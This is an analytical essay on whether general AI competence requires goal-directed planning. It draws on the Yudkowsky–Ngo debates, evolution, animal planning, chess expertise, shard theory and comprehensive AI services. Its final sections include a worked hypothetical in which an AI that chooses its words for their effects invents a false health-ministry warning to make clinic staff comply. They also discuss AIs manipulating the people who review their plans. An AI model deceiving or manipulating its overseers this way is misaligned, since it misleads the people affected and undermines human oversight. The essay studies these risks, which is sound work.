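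Yudkowsky and Soares then compare spiders with beavers. A spider may have fifty thousand neurons for everything it does. They guess that a beaver, by contrast, probably has enough to imagine how a few more twigs would affect a leak. They claim more generally that planning with a world model extends to new situations faster than memorised responses do. They add that even partial planning must be useful, because otherwise a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's and used as little energy. But a larger brain can also help by storing more responses or processing finer senses, so we can't tell from its size alone how much of it is used for planning. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3* defines wanting as reliably steering towards certain outcomes despite obstacles, whatever the system feels, which is the behavioural sense of consequentialism.

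Yudkowsky also uses human evolution to support a different conclusion, that the goals a selection process produces differ from its criterion. People use contraception, for example. His early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* observes that natural selection depends on actual consequences whereas brains can imagine them, and asks why people nonetheless have so many motives besides reproduction. Critics have proposed other comparisons for this purpose, such as selective breeding in *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*. The conclusion about goals is independent of the one about planning. Selection could have produced planners who wanted only to reproduce, or animals with many different wants and no ability to plan. Premises 3 and 4 depend only on the conclusion about planning.

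### A brain from 7.5 megabytes

Ngo's first objection was the genomic bottleneck. In Alexander and Yudkowsky's conversation, Yudkowsky estimated how narrow it is. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 750 megabytes in all. Yudkowsky supposed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the wiring of the brain:

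750 MB × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 MB.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The genes' 7.5 megabytes is 60 million bits, or roughly one bit for every 1.7 million synapses. The genes can't record where the water is or how to make a spear, so they can only set up ways for each child to learn such things from scratch.

Ngo argued that people cope so well with novelty because parents can't pass on their knowledge through their genes. If they could, selection would have favoured general learners less, and individuals would have been much worse at new tasks. Yudkowsky agreed. A neural network has no comparable limit, because gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and each step starts from where the last one ended. In the first conversation, Yudkowsky said that a system whose network only memorised patterns, with a separate program doing the search, would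 plausibly be slower to generalise dangerously than one whose design imposed something like the genomic bottleneck.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge the difference. Selection on human ancestors could learn only a handful of bits per generation, they write, whereas gradient descent calculates a correction to billions of parameters from every batch of text. They use this to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallower than people. Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must run in sequence. It can therefore take only about 500 successive steps before it produces the next piece of text, though it performs billions of operations in parallel. Their "wild guess" was that such a model is mostly an enormous collection of shallow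 memorised patterns that overlap and fit together, with some deeper structures among them.

They expected this gap to close, and thought developers might close it by continuing to improve the same kind of model, finding better ways to train on long chains of reasoning, or coming up with a new design. In August 2025 they wrote that the latest models already seemed somewhat less shallow than those of the year before.

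Still, their concession weakens the evolutionary case for premise 3. If a tight bottleneck made human learning general, then human evolution is poor evidence that gradient descent will produce a general method rather than a mass of memorised ones. Some other pressure would have to favour the general method. The novelty of the tasks might, since a system can't memorise answers that nobody has found yet. But that is the earlier argument about rule books and planners, which doesn't depend on human evolution.

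### Tasks close to power

Ngo also pointed out that human ancestors got a lot of practice at something close to gaining power. They had to survive in a harsh environment, and their societies rewarded people who dominated others. He thought people want to take over the world mainly because it is so similar to taking over a tribe. By contrast, selection had done very little to make brains good at science. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

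Yudkowsky accepted this "in a certain broad sense". He thought that people who didn't know what science and taking over the world have in common would overestimate how good an AI could get at science without also getting good at taking over the world. He allowed that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

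They also disagreed about why people seek power. Tallinn suggested that differences between men and women might be evidence of an evolved drive. Yudkowsky replied that a female Eliezer Yudkowsky would also be trying to save the world or take it over. Men might do so for "nonsmart reasons", he said, but sufficiently smart men and women follow the same reasoning. He also mentioned the mathematician John von Neumann, who was not a narrow specialist and had opinions about politics. These examples are weak evidence about AI because all human brains share an evolutionary history, and a mathematician's ambition may be inherited or may come from reasoning.

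Others have made Ngo's point about AI in general. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, reports the view of the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun that AIs have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, because they will not have evolved by natural selection. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would want power for its own sake, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would plan, since an agent can plan without wanting to dominate.

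The alignment researcher Beth Barnes questioned Ngo's view of which tasks are similar. She wrote that surviving in a chimpanzee society has little in common with doing science, and that predicting the world may be much closer to influencing it. If so, an AI trained only on prediction would be closer to being able to influence the world than human ancestors were to being able to do science. Barnes added that she wasn't defending Yudkowsky's position, which Ngo thought was too strong for her point to justify.

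### What chimpanzees lacked

Paul Christiano had argued that chimpanzees are poor at technology because evolution wasn't primarily selecting them for technological skill. Ngo developed this argument in a document of 25 September 2021, which appears with comments in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He thought it unlikely that the brain's basic algorithms had changed much since humans and chimpanzees diverged, because the brains are so similar and the time was so short. He attributed most of the gap to various small adaptations that direct general intelligence towards learning useful skills. Such adaptations bring little benefit until there is a culture to learn from, and culture builds up only if people pass it on accurately.

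A simple model shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose that each generation invents c techniques and also retains a fraction f of everything the previous generation knew. The number of known techniques K then settles where K = fK + c, so

K = c / (1 − f).

If each generation retains half of what its parents knew, a people's knowledge, K, is twice what one generation can invent. K rises to 100 times that amount if they retain 99%, and to 1,000 times if they retain 99.9%. A slight improvement in memory or speech that raised retention from 99% to 99.9% could therefore multiply a people's knowledge by ten without making anyone a better planner.

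In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues more broadly that people depend on know-how that no individual could have worked out alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived. They ate nardoo, a local fern, as the Aboriginal people did, but they hadn't learned how to prepare it safely, and their general intelligence did not make up for this in time.

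In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees access to a box that released peanuts if an animal fetched a ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and closed the drawer. None of them solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. So chimpanzees can learn from each other what they don't invent, and the human advantage may be one of degree, as Ngo's account requires.

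Culture may also have adapted to brains that already existed. The evolutionary neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that speech needed no new mental machinery because spoken language came to sound like collisions and other events among solid objects, which ape brains could already process well.

A rival explanation attributes more of human intelligence to the individual brain. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes a paper with mathematical results in which small differences in memory capacity lead to large differences in ability. Jessica Cantlon, one of the researchers, thinks the differences in degree between humans and other primates eventually amount to differences in kind. This explanation supports Yudkowsky's view that one capacity serves many tasks. But it doesn't require a new method of thinking, and a larger memory could hold more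 stored responses as well as longer plans.

Ngo concluded that if culture caused the human leap, AI can't repeat it in the same way, because language models learn from human culture from the start. Carl Shulman answered that other abilities could have equally disproportionate effects. For instance, a mind that makes fewer mistakes per step could be far better at long chains of reasoning, as in engineering or strategy. AIs might also develop forms of culture that wouldn't work among humans.

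In Ngo and Yudkowsky's later conversation, Yudkowsky took culture as a reason to expect other strange thresholds in the history of AI. For example, developers can plausibly run more and more of an AI, whereas people can't join or enlarge their brains. Ngo expected fewer thresholds because people would be there to do whatever an AI still couldn't. He thought humans would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been around to teach them.

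Ngo also said that Yudkowsky had never given a compelling alternative account of what separates humans from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that he had a more detailed picture but would not publish it because, he said, a correct list of what systems like GPT-3 lack would help people build AGI. Other people can examine Ngo's explanation, which fits the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains, but they can't evaluate an account that Yudkowsky keeps private.

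### What evolution trained

In 2022 Soares described a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to carry over to fields far from its training while the properties that made it seem safe do not. He expected that the AI would need no explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human leap in ability had a specific cause that AI training lacks.

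Pope distinguishes evolution from learning within a lifetime. He supposes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the species once. When most animals die, everything they learned is lost. Once human culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

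Nobody trains AI like this. Developers put most of their computation into one large run, and gradient descent changes the same parameters that produce the behaviour, so an AI has no vast store of discarded learning to recover. Alexander had made a similar point in his conversation with Yudkowsky, saying that evolution and childhood learning happen at different times and by different algorithms in humans, but in one step for an AI. Yudkowsky agreed, though he didn't believe that AGI would come entirely from systems that learn that way.

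Pope's argument is mostly about how fast abilities grow, and premises 3 and 4 are not about speed. But he also argues that human generality came from each generation widening the range of things the next could learn from, partly through science, rather than from a small change to the brain. If he is right, human history gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to broaden suddenly while its training data stay the same. His account counts against premise 4, because a child who learns nuclear engineering is trained on it, through books that earlier people wrote, and no single mind got from handaxes to reactors unaided.

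Pope's post led one reader to give up the usual evolution analogies. In the comments, someone asked this reader whether training on very long chains of reasoning brings the evolutionary pattern back, since the model then does a lot of thinking between updates. The reader answered that two differences remain. Developers can have gradient descent act on the content of the reasoning, whereas genes don't record what an animal saw. The model also keeps what it knew before each chain began.

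In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons about it. He prefers to compare the genome with programmers' code, and a person's learning from birth with the training run. But he thinks Pope accounts only for how ideas get passed on, when people also have to pick out the good ones and keep building on them.

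Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. No new data reach them, but they come out knowing more mathematics. They don't need proof-checking software, because they have a sense of which ideas fit together, and that sense improves with use. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available AI models did not yet learn this way to any significant degree, because what they worked out in one session didn't permanently change what they knew. He expected future systems to learn this way in every field.

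His correction limits what the argument from culture can show. Culture can preserve the design of a reactor, and so can explain why chimpanzees have none. But people had to contribute each part of that design and decide which experiments were worth doing, so the physicists who designed the first reactors still had to plan. It remains open whether they could plan so widely because planning is general by nature or because each had spent decades learning physics.

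*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) draws on both Pope and Byrnes and suggests that the important variable is how closely the learning is supervised. Evolution never intervened while a person was learning the wrong things, but developers can intervene while a system is, at least as long as they understand what it is learning.

### One success, and other animals

Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens by default, so it depends on how often narrow selection leads to general intelligence. Human evolution is a single case, and people observe it only because it succeeded. Suppose that selection on a planet like Earth has probability p of producing a species that can build reactors. Anyone who wonders about p belongs to such a species, and will see one success on their own planet whether p is one in ten or one in a billion. Human existence therefore shows that selection can produce general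 intelligence without rewarding each skill separately, but by itself it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

Other lineages are better evidence, because people would be here to study crows whether or not crows could plan. In 2007, Yudkowsky knew of no animal outside the primates that could backchain. Romana Gruber and colleagues have since tested crows on a task that required using one tool to get another and then using the second to get food (*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, 2019). The crows couldn't see one stage from the next, and some of the apparatus was a distraction. They succeeded by keeping in mind where the hidden tools were and what each was for. The last common ancestor of crows and apes lived more than 300 million years ago, so planning probably evolved separately in the two lineages.

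Ravens don't regularly use tools in the wild, but Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017) that ravens chose a tool and kept it for a box that would only be available later. This ability seems to extend beyond the tasks that natural selection acted on. Johan Lind disputed that interpretation in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). He simulated a learner that only stores values for responses, and it could reproduce results like the ravens'. The birds had already learned that the tool led to food, so they may have chosen it for its stored value, without picturing the box.

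Octopuses would be an especially informative case. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Most species live alone, and their young get no teaching, so culture or competition to outwit group members could not easily explain any planning they do. In 2009, Julian Finn and colleagues described veined octopuses that carry coconut shells across the sea floor and later assemble them into a shelter. The shells are only a burden while the octopus carries them, which suggests foresight, but an inherited routine could produce the same behaviour. Researchers would have to change the task, as they did with the crows, to distinguish foresight from routine.

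If the crow results hold up, some ability to plan has evolved at least twice, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that selection tends to produce it. Only the human lineage has gone from there to building reactors. Crows have been under selection for reproductive success for as long as human ancestors have, but researchers have mainly found them planning how to get and store food.

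## Competence as a collection of skills tied to contexts

Crows' narrow planning is easy to explain if competence is a collection of skills, each tied to the situations where it developed. Ngo raised this possibility in 2021, mainly as an objection to Yudkowsky. Others have since developed it into theories with their own predictions. Most of them allow for planning, but differ from Yudkowsky's view on what directs the planning and how far it extends.

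### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory in 2022 as an account of how human values form. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The sight activates the person's reward system, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a shard that favours friends' company and is most active in situations like the earlier ones.

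A young child's shards are close to reflexes. A toddler who has enjoyed juice grabs the pouch in front of them. Once the child has a world model, the same influence can favour walking to the kitchen, because the child predicts that there will be juice there. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for and against plans. Write aᵢ(c) for how active shard i is in context c, and bᵢ(x) for its bid on plan x, which is negative if the shard opposes the plan. In the simplest version, the person picks the plan with the highest total

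B(x, c) = Σ aᵢ(c) · bᵢ(x).

Suppose someone is considering taking a friend to lunch next week. A friendship shard bids 1 for the plan and a thrift shard bids 2 against it, and each bid is multiplied by how active its shard is. When the person is with the friend, the activations are 0.9 for friendship and 0.2 for thrift, so the total is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the person books a table. At home with a bank statement, the activations are 0.2 and 0.9, so the total is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6 and the person cancels. The lunch and its price haven't changed. A planner with one fixed score would make the same decision in both places unless it had learned something new in between.

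Shard theory therefore predicts that cues affect choices even when they carry no information about outcomes. It also predicts that what a system pursues in a new situation depends on which training situations the new one resembles. The evidence from Brown and Young's maze agents is inconclusive, because a fixed set of scores for each agent predicted most of its choices.

A more precise test of shard theory would require a more precise definition of a shard. Readers of Pope and Turner's essay asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons can move from one shard to another, and the theory doesn't specify either. Shard theory is also compatible with more unity than its name suggests. *Broad Picture of Human Values* draws on it to reconcile people's changing preferences with a single utility function that stays the same across lifetimes and cultures.

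### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from how people develop AI and what they use it for. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator, for example, would need to know a great deal about history, science and engineering, but it would stop after finishing each translation.

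On Drexler's account, a set of AI services becomes general when it includes one that develops new services. People could then automate any task they liked, including AI research, without building an agent that pursues open-ended goals. Agents would be one kind of product among others. A single service might still search for something, such as a molecule that binds to a given protein. Drexler can therefore accept that hard problems require search and still reject the conclusion that the whole system searches for ways to reach one outcome.

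The theory also seemed to predict that developers would train a separate system for each task, and this prediction failed. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler agreed that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the services model still described how people used AI, because they adapted general models to particular tasks through further training and instructions. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

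Foundation models support premise 3 to the extent that one training run produced many abilities at once. But those abilities may not share a method, since one network can contain many methods.

Drexler's later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes AI as a resource for designing and producing things rather than an entity that might cooperate or rebel. He observes that systems with many components have become dominant and that coordinating those components has become central. This version depends on what does the coordinating, whereas the earlier one depended on separate training for each task.

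### Planning without a fixed goal

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepts more of Yudkowsky's argument. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), nostalgebraist treats planning, proving theorems and inferring what others think as tools that work for many purposes, but questions the further assumption that a powerful AI would have a fixed final goal and an outermost process, which nostalgebraist calls a wrapper, that uses every other ability to serve that goal.

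An AI's competence comes from its skills, not from the wrapper that directs them toward a fixed goal. If an AI that wants paperclips plays chess well, it does so because of its chess routine, since it can't work out how to win from wanting paperclips. Humans seem to do without a wrapper. They can plan a chess move or, in Arbital's example, how to get a carton of milk, but their goals change over the years and they often welcome the change. nostalgebraist asks why an AI couldn't also be like this, uncertain about morality and open to persuasion. Humans might still cease to be the dominant species with such an AI, which nostalgebraist thought would be bad, but much less bad than what an AI with a wrapper would lead to.

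Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in the replies to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, wrote that Yudkowsky expects goals to start out unstable and become more stable, because agents with stable goals steer the future more effectively. Bensinger imagined Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so each has reason to restrain the other, but they could instead compromise and stop wasting effort. The person with the lunch booking has a milder form of this problem. If the restaurant keeps a deposit each time they cancel, they lose money and still get no lunch. A rule such as one lunch a month could serve both shards better.

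Another reader, TekhneMakre, argued that anyone who has a large effect on the world must have taken actions that add up to it, and that the larger the effect, the more closely their behaviour resembles the pursuit of one goal. TekhneMakre also thought that a mind whose goals keep shifting would still seek most of the things that are useful for nearly any goal.

Pope drew a different conclusion from the same pressure towards agreement. He expected a learning system's values to depend strongly on the situation and to keep developing. For example, a person choosing a charity finds that ordinary values such as "don't steal" are little help, and adopts utilitarianism. Utilitarianism also has implications for stealing, so the person restricts or amends it until it fits with the older values. The values become more consistent, but the process has no fixed central goal and can start again when the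 person meets another new problem.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that selection pressure in training favours wrappers. A commenter objected that an agent may care about something that only correlates with the training criterion and still do just as well on it. Selection then can't determine which of the two the agent will care about. The commenter also didn't think the post had shown that wrappers are a natural structure for minds. Bensinger's argument is better, because it gives a reason for change that an agent could notice for itself. But it applies to people as well, and few people organise their lives around one goal. An AI might go further than people do because it could alter itself more easily. Whether it would do so before it had a stable goal to protect depends on how much its internal conflicts hinder it.

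### Chess masters and scrambled boards

Human experts have trained for years on one kind of problem, so studying them can test how separate skills are. Psychologists have studied chess players most closely. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud about a position. He found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but masters considered better moves. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

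Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether masters recall chess positions well because they have better memories in general. Herbert Simon had also helped build the General Problem Solver. A master, a strong club player and a beginner each looked at positions for five seconds and then set up what they remembered. Some positions came from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and others had the pieces on random squares.

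On the real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. On the random positions, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner did on real ones. Chase and Simon concluded that strong players store familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but if each item is a chunk of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces. The master's recall hardly depended on recognising the position. In a further set of nine positions, he recognised four and recalled 83% of the pieces in those, against 79% in the rest.

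With only three players and a handful of random boards, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled later work on experts in chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. The materials included scrambled chess positions, shuffled lines of code and, for taxi drivers, lists of streets. Experts recalled more than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data (903 people), the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished.

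This small advantage fits the chunk theory, because some familiar groups turn up by chance even on a scrambled board. A better general memory would also produce it, but chess masters don't appear to have one. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) reports that, according to a literature review by Hearst and Knott, even masters who can play many games at once blindfold have a general memory no better than average. A master's skill at remembering positions is therefore mostly tied to chess. These experiments measured memory, but a player who remembers a position still has to choose a move.

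### Transfer and the general factor

If practice at one demanding task strengthened a general problem-solving pattern, it should improve performance on very different tasks, an effect psychologists call far transfer. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Sala and Gobet found that chess lessons raised children's school and cognitive test scores by about a third of a standard deviation on average. But many of the studies compared these children only with others who got no special lessons, so the gain could have come from extra attention or the excitement of something new. In 2017, in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet reviewed training in chess, music and working memory. They found smaller effects in the better-designed studies and concluded that far transfer rarely occurs.

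This is evidence against the idea that competence in one field brings competence in others. It is weaker evidence against a shared pattern, because a child can already plan before the first chess lesson, and the lessons may add chess knowledge while hardly changing that ability. To test whether training creates the ability to plan, researchers would need learners that start without it, such as neural networks with random parameters. A language model that developers train further on a narrow task is more like the child, because it may already be able to plan.

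Results from intelligence tests seem to be evidence against the view that abilities are entirely separate. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Similarly, people who do well on tests of vocabulary also tend to do well on tests of arithmetic, spatial reasoning and memory. A single statistical factor, called the general factor or g, often accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation among people in a broad set of tests.

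But g needn't correspond to one mechanism. Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that many small independent abilities could produce the same correlations. Suppose that a mind has N such abilities, which vary equally from person to person, and that each test score is the sum of a random selection of them. If one test draws on a fraction p of the abilities and another on a fraction q, they share about pqN. The correlation between the tests is then

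pqN / √(pN · qN) = √(pq).

If every test draws on half the abilities, any two tests correlate at about 0.5, even though no ability is common to all tests.

The general factor (g) also measures differences between people. If everyone had the same planning mechanism and it worked equally well in everyone, it would contribute nothing to g, however much they all depended on it, so a weak general factor would not rule out a universal planner. A strong one is compatible with a collection of overlapping skills. But the general factor does show that the skills people use in different tests are not independent, which makes it implausible that competence is simply a collection of separate skills.

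### Experts who look further ahead

De Groot's finding suggested that experts learn better patterns but don't search more. Chess is so complicated that it is hard to infer from someone's moves how far ahead they looked. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game, where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, trying to get four in a row. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, far too many to memorise.

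The researchers built a computer model of a player. It gives each position a rough value by adding up the weights of its features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. Then it looks ahead along the line of play that currently seems best, values the new positions, and drops unpromising lines. Random noise and overlooked features lead it to make mistakes as people do. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and used it to infer how far ahead that person planned. In one experiment with 40 players, it predicted 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to. The squares it considered in its search also resembled those that people looked at.

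In the learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. They gained about 90 Elo points, enough for an expected score of about 63% against a player at their original level. By the last session, they planned about one move further ahead than in the first. The researchers attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' weights for the features didn't improve. The researchers also found deeper planning in 1,000 users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games, but these users started with poorer weights and improved those too.

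In another experiment, players with 20 seconds per move planned further ahead than players with 5 seconds but were no stronger, apparently because they also overlooked more features. The depth of planning is an estimate from the model, and van Opheusden and colleagues found that this estimate is lower if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change, though it still increases with practice.

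The study also suggests that pattern recognition and search help each other. Expert players were better at reconstructing exactly the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose that experts recognise these features faster, which lets them evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead. On this account, the chunks that Chase and Simon found help make deeper search possible.

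Researchers still dispute how much chess skill depends on patterns and how much on search. Gobet and Waters treat the question as open in *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the four-in-a-row study. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Some studies found no difference in search between chess experts and novices. In others, time pressure or counting backwards while choosing a move harmed experts more, as one would expect if experts depend more on search. One proposal is that search accounts for the progress from novice to expert, and patterns for the further step to grandmaster. In 12.5 million online games, players, especially stronger ones, spent more time on positions where planning helped more.

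Human expertise thus supports Yudkowsky in that getting better at a hard task can mean doing more outcome-directed search, even when stored patterns improve too. But it also supports Ngo, because the search depends on knowledge of that task, and years of practicing it in chess seem to do little for performance elsewhere.

### What combines the skills

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view can answer that separate skills are not enough for a new problem, because something has to combine them. Suppose a drug is being developed by separate services that search the literature, design molecules, run laboratory robots and plan trials. When an experiment fails unexpectedly, something has to determine whether to change the molecule, repair a robot or go back to the literature. If a person decides this, that person is doing the planning. If a program always calls the services in the same order, it will fail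 when a problem requires a different order. If a model works out a new order by backchaining from the desired drug, it is choosing actions by their outcomes across all the services.

An animal can coordinate several skills without having to predict what any of them will lead to. A lamprey, an eel-like fish, has brain regions for tracking prey, fleeing and building a nest. Each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, and the strongest signal determines what the fish does. If this counted as consequentialism, the term would just be another name for a collection of skills, and the question of whether general competence requires it would be too easy to answer.

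The answer makes a difference if it specifies that the combining process can find sequences nobody has practised. Suppose a system has 20 skills and a problem requires using four of them in the right order. If skills can repeat, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences. If training covers 1,000 of these and the system can then work out the right sequence for most new problems, it must have some general way to combine skills rather than a list of stored sequences. A theory that treats competence as only a list of responses to familiar contexts would then be wrong.

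Such a result would be compatible with the views of nostalgebraist, who already grants general planning, and with shard theory, in which shards bid on plans for new situations. It would not settle which skills the planner considers in a given context or what score it uses to choose among them. A drug-development system might combine all four services in new ways without considering how to deceive the staff, much like MacDermott's research AI. Defenders would still need Gillen's argument that capable planners come to draw on everything they know.

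The combining process may contain little knowledge of its own, as with the General Problem Solver. The four-in-a-row model's method of looking ahead could also work in chess, but the features and weights that make it play like a person would be useless there. If larger systems are built in a similar way, one search procedure would serve many fields, as Yudkowsky argues, but most of the competence, and much of what determines which plans score well, would have to be learned separately for each field, as his critics argue.

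## Computing plans and having goals

A navigation program can work out the fastest way to the airport without trying to get anyone there. It computes a new route if the driver misses a turn, but does nothing if the driver parks and goes home. An AI that combines skills from many fields might also plan how to reach outcomes without having the goal of getting its plans carried out. Ngo thought in 2021 that such an AI would be much safer than one with goals of its own, and Paul Christiano made a similar argument in 2023.

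### Planning for a described situation

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's second conversation, Ngo first asked about a planner that only writes its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky didn't think this made it safe. He said that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email. He wanted to know what criterion the AI would use to select the plans that people saw.

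Ngo then returned to the visual cortex, which doesn't choose which objects to recognise for the sake of some result, and asked why a planning system couldn't output plans in the same way. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the reply. Ngo guessed that it would be about feedback, since an AI rewarded for plans that people rate highly may learn to write plans that get high ratings instead of plans that are good. Yudkowsky said that asking for a planner that was not consequentialist about its plans was asking for "nonwet water", because even if training avoided the feedback problem, the system would still output plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them.

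So Ngo made his distinction more exact. Suppose a system is given a situation and a goal, and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. If the situation doesn't exist, the plan would work there, but the system isn't achieving anything in the real world. In his summary of 10 September, Ngo wrote that such an AI does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. A consequentialist, in his sense, also uses its problem-solving skills to choose its own actions, including what it says.

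The difference shows up in what the two kinds of AI would write. Take the clinic that has to keep its vaccine cold, and suppose the best plan is to fetch fuel for the generator. If the staff carry it out, the vaccine survives with probability 0.9, and otherwise it spoils. The AI can describe the plan plainly, in which case the staff follow it with probability 0.7, or it can add an invented warning from the health ministry, which raises that to 0.95. Write x for a plan, m for a message and s(o) for the score of outcome o. Ngo's planner scores the plan:

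V(x) = Σ P(o | someone carries out x) · s(o).

This is 0.9 however the AI words the plan, so the planner has no reason to invent anything. An AI that chooses its words for their effects scores the message:

W(m) = Σ P(o | the AI outputs m) · s(o).

The plain message gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the false warning gets 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86, so this AI lies to the staff.

### One line of code

Yudkowsky agreed that the idea of a planner for hypothetical situations was coherent. But he said that if someone gives it the actual world as its hypothetical situation, it becomes the dangerous kind of consequentialist without gaining any new drive or capacity for caring. He thought the danger came from the structure of planning, and that people were wrong to imagine a deep psychological difference between the two systems.

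Soares, who was moderating, expected some readers to object that a planner given the real situation still only describes a plan that would work if somebody executed it, while the frightening kind of AI executes its plans directly. Yudkowsky accepted this difference but answered that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening kind, meaning that a programmer could use a single command to pass its output to something that carries it out.

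In the clinic example, an AI that knows everything about the real clinic still has no reason to invent a warning, as long as it scores plans on the assumption that someone carries them out. But if a program executes every plan automatically, outputting a plan is the same event as carrying it out, so V and W are equal. Yudkowsky's answer is therefore right about automated planners. Where people read the plans and decide whether to carry them out, Ngo's distinction removes the danger that the AI manipulates its readers, but not the danger of plans that are harmful in themselves. If the cheapest way to get fuel is to cheat the depot, an AI that scores plans by V has no reason to leave that out.

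Yudkowsky thought a planner of Ngo's kind would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that gradient descent would produce one, because training a system on hypothetical situations doesn't guarantee that it will care only about them, just as selection for reproduction didn't produce animals that care only about reproducing. He also pointed out that a plan that kills the operators in an imagined situation might kill them in the real one too.

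Ngo conceded that the part of a plan that solves the problem and the part that manipulates whoever carries it out are not different in kind and can't be cleanly separated. But he thought training could make the first much larger than the second, for example if the AI could only output a short, high-level description of each plan. Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. He could easily write a safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but an AI would have to understand a great many complicated things to produce a short plan that people could use and had not thought of. This is a good argument that a short output doesn't make the planner less capable. It doesn't fully answer Ngo's point, because two sentences leave much less room than two hundred pages for persuasion or for steps nobody understands.

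Soares held that the consequentialism is "in the plan, not the cognition", and he applied this to people who supervise an AI as well. He counted a loop in which the AI keeps replanning and people keep re-evaluating as a plan, and if the loop works reliably, it must contain ways of staying on target. That seems right, but the people choose part of the target and can change it partway through. Ngo wanted them to have this control, which they lose if they stop checking. By 2026, developers routinely run language models as agents, with a program that carries out their plans step by step, so many systems already have the extra line of code.

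### One planner, many goals

Soares returned to the subject in 2023, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He wrote that AI at the time was poor at long projects and showed little behaviour that looked like wanting, and that these were "more-or-less the same fact". He used "wanting" to mean that a system keeps steering back towards some target whatever obstacles it meets.

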